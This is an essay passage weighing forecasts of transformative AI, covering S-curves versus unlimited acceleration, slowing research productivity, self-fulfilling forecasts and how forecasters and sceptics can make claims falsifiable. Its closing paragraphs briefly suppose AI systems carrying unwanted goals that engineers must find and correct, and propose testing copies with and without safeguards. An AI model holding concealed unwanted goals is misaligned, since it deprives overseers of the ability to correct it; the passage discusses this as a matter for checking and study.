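Beliefs about history influence which of these accounts people find plausible. Leaving aside whether the change would be good or bad, Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide the debate into "transformationalists", who expect AI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. In their view, the two camps disagree about three things that technical knowledge cannot settle: whether a machine can be intelligent, how far ahead anyone can forecast, and whether technology will keep accelerating.

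The third disagreement, over whether progress will keep accelerating, has a long history. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams, who had noticed how fast coal production was doubling, predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Ray Kurzweil also expects acceleration to continue. He accepts that each single technology levels off in an S-curve, but thinks that a steeper one always follows. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replies that the whole of human progress is probably one large S-curve and that people are living near its middle.

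The two are hard to tell apart in advance. Suppose one quantity doubles every year without limit and another grows in an S-curve towards a ceiling of 1,000, and both start at 1:

| Year | Unlimited doubling | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |

After five years the curves differ by about 3 per cent, less than the error in most historical data. Modis ran into this problem in 2005, when he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72 per cent of people. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92 per cent and still rising.

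A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Fisher and Severini cite, adds evidence of a slowdown. It found that research productivity was halving about every 13 years, so firms and governments need ever more researchers to keep up the same pace. Transformationalists can reply that AI might supply those researchers. The dispute then depends on whether AI removes obstacles faster than new ones appear. Evidence about the use of AI in research could change people's minds about this, so Fisher and Severini are too quick to treat the question as beyond scientific proof.

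They also argue that transformationalists bear a heavy burden because all their assumptions must be true at once. If each of three assumptions had an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, all three would hold only about half the time. This is a good argument against calling the transformation inevitable. But AI could become dangerous without endless growth, since an S-curve with a high enough ceiling would reach a dangerous level before it flattened. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue mainly from how engineers train AI systems, not from long historical trends.

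Fisher and Severini observe that belief in rapid progress can help bring it about. If governments and companies think that advanced AI is inevitable and that whoever builds it first will gain a great deal, they race to build it. Many of the alarms about bombs, computers and chemicals led people to prevent what they feared. A forecast of powerful AI can instead speed up its development, even when the forecaster intends it as a warning.

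### Advice for forecasters

Forecasters can make a warning easier to check by stating the date, the size and the form of the harm separately and attaching probabilities to them. Here is an invented forecast about unemployment in that style:

| Part | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Date | By 31 December 2030 |
| Size | American unemployment above 10 per cent for six months in a row |
| Form | Office workers lose a larger share of their jobs than manual workers |
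| Probability of that date and size | 20 per cent under present policies, 10 per cent if the government subsidises hiring |
| Probability of that form, if unemployment rises that far | 70 per cent |
| What would count as failure | The rate stays at 10 per cent or below, or manual workers lose as large a share |
| Precautions to record | Subsidies, retraining and limits on AI, with dates and costs |

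Forecasters can avoid the problem of Kennedy's "unless we are successful" by giving two probabilities that unemployment will reach a stated level by a stated date, one if the government acts and one if it doesn't. If the government subsidises hiring and unemployment stays low, readers can then check the forecast for those conditions. They still can't judge a 20 per cent forecast by one result, since it should fail four times out of five. But if someone makes fifty separate forecasts at 20 per cent and only one comes true, that person is exaggerating.

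Sceptics should also say what would prove them wrong. Andreessen asks people who fear AI what would falsify their hypothesis, and it is fair to ask him the same. Narayanan and Kapoor could say how quickly AI would have to take over most of the work in a regulated profession before they gave up their view that AI will spread slowly. Kulveit and colleagues could specify a fall in workers' share of national income or of taxes paid, and say what they would conclude if neither fall occurred by 2035.

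Forecasts of human extinction are the hardest to assess, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct one. Yudkowsky and Soares also do not predict how AI would cause extinction, arguing that a chess player can be sure of losing to a much stronger opponent without knowing the moves. That is reasonable, but it leaves little to check beforehand. They could still say which observations would lower their estimate, such as several years in which AI systems did most AI research while engineers repeatedly found and corrected unwanted goals. Anyone whose estimate would not change after that should say so in advance.

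The record of precautions should cover who took them, when, at what cost, and which systems went without. Researchers can also test copies of the same AI system in isolation, with and without a safeguard, and publish the failures of both. Almost nobody made this comparison before the year 2000. If the unprotected copies behave just as well, the danger in those tests was small or the tests were too easy. If they fail much more often, the safeguard is preventing failures, and a year without major failures afterwards is not evidence that the alarm was false.
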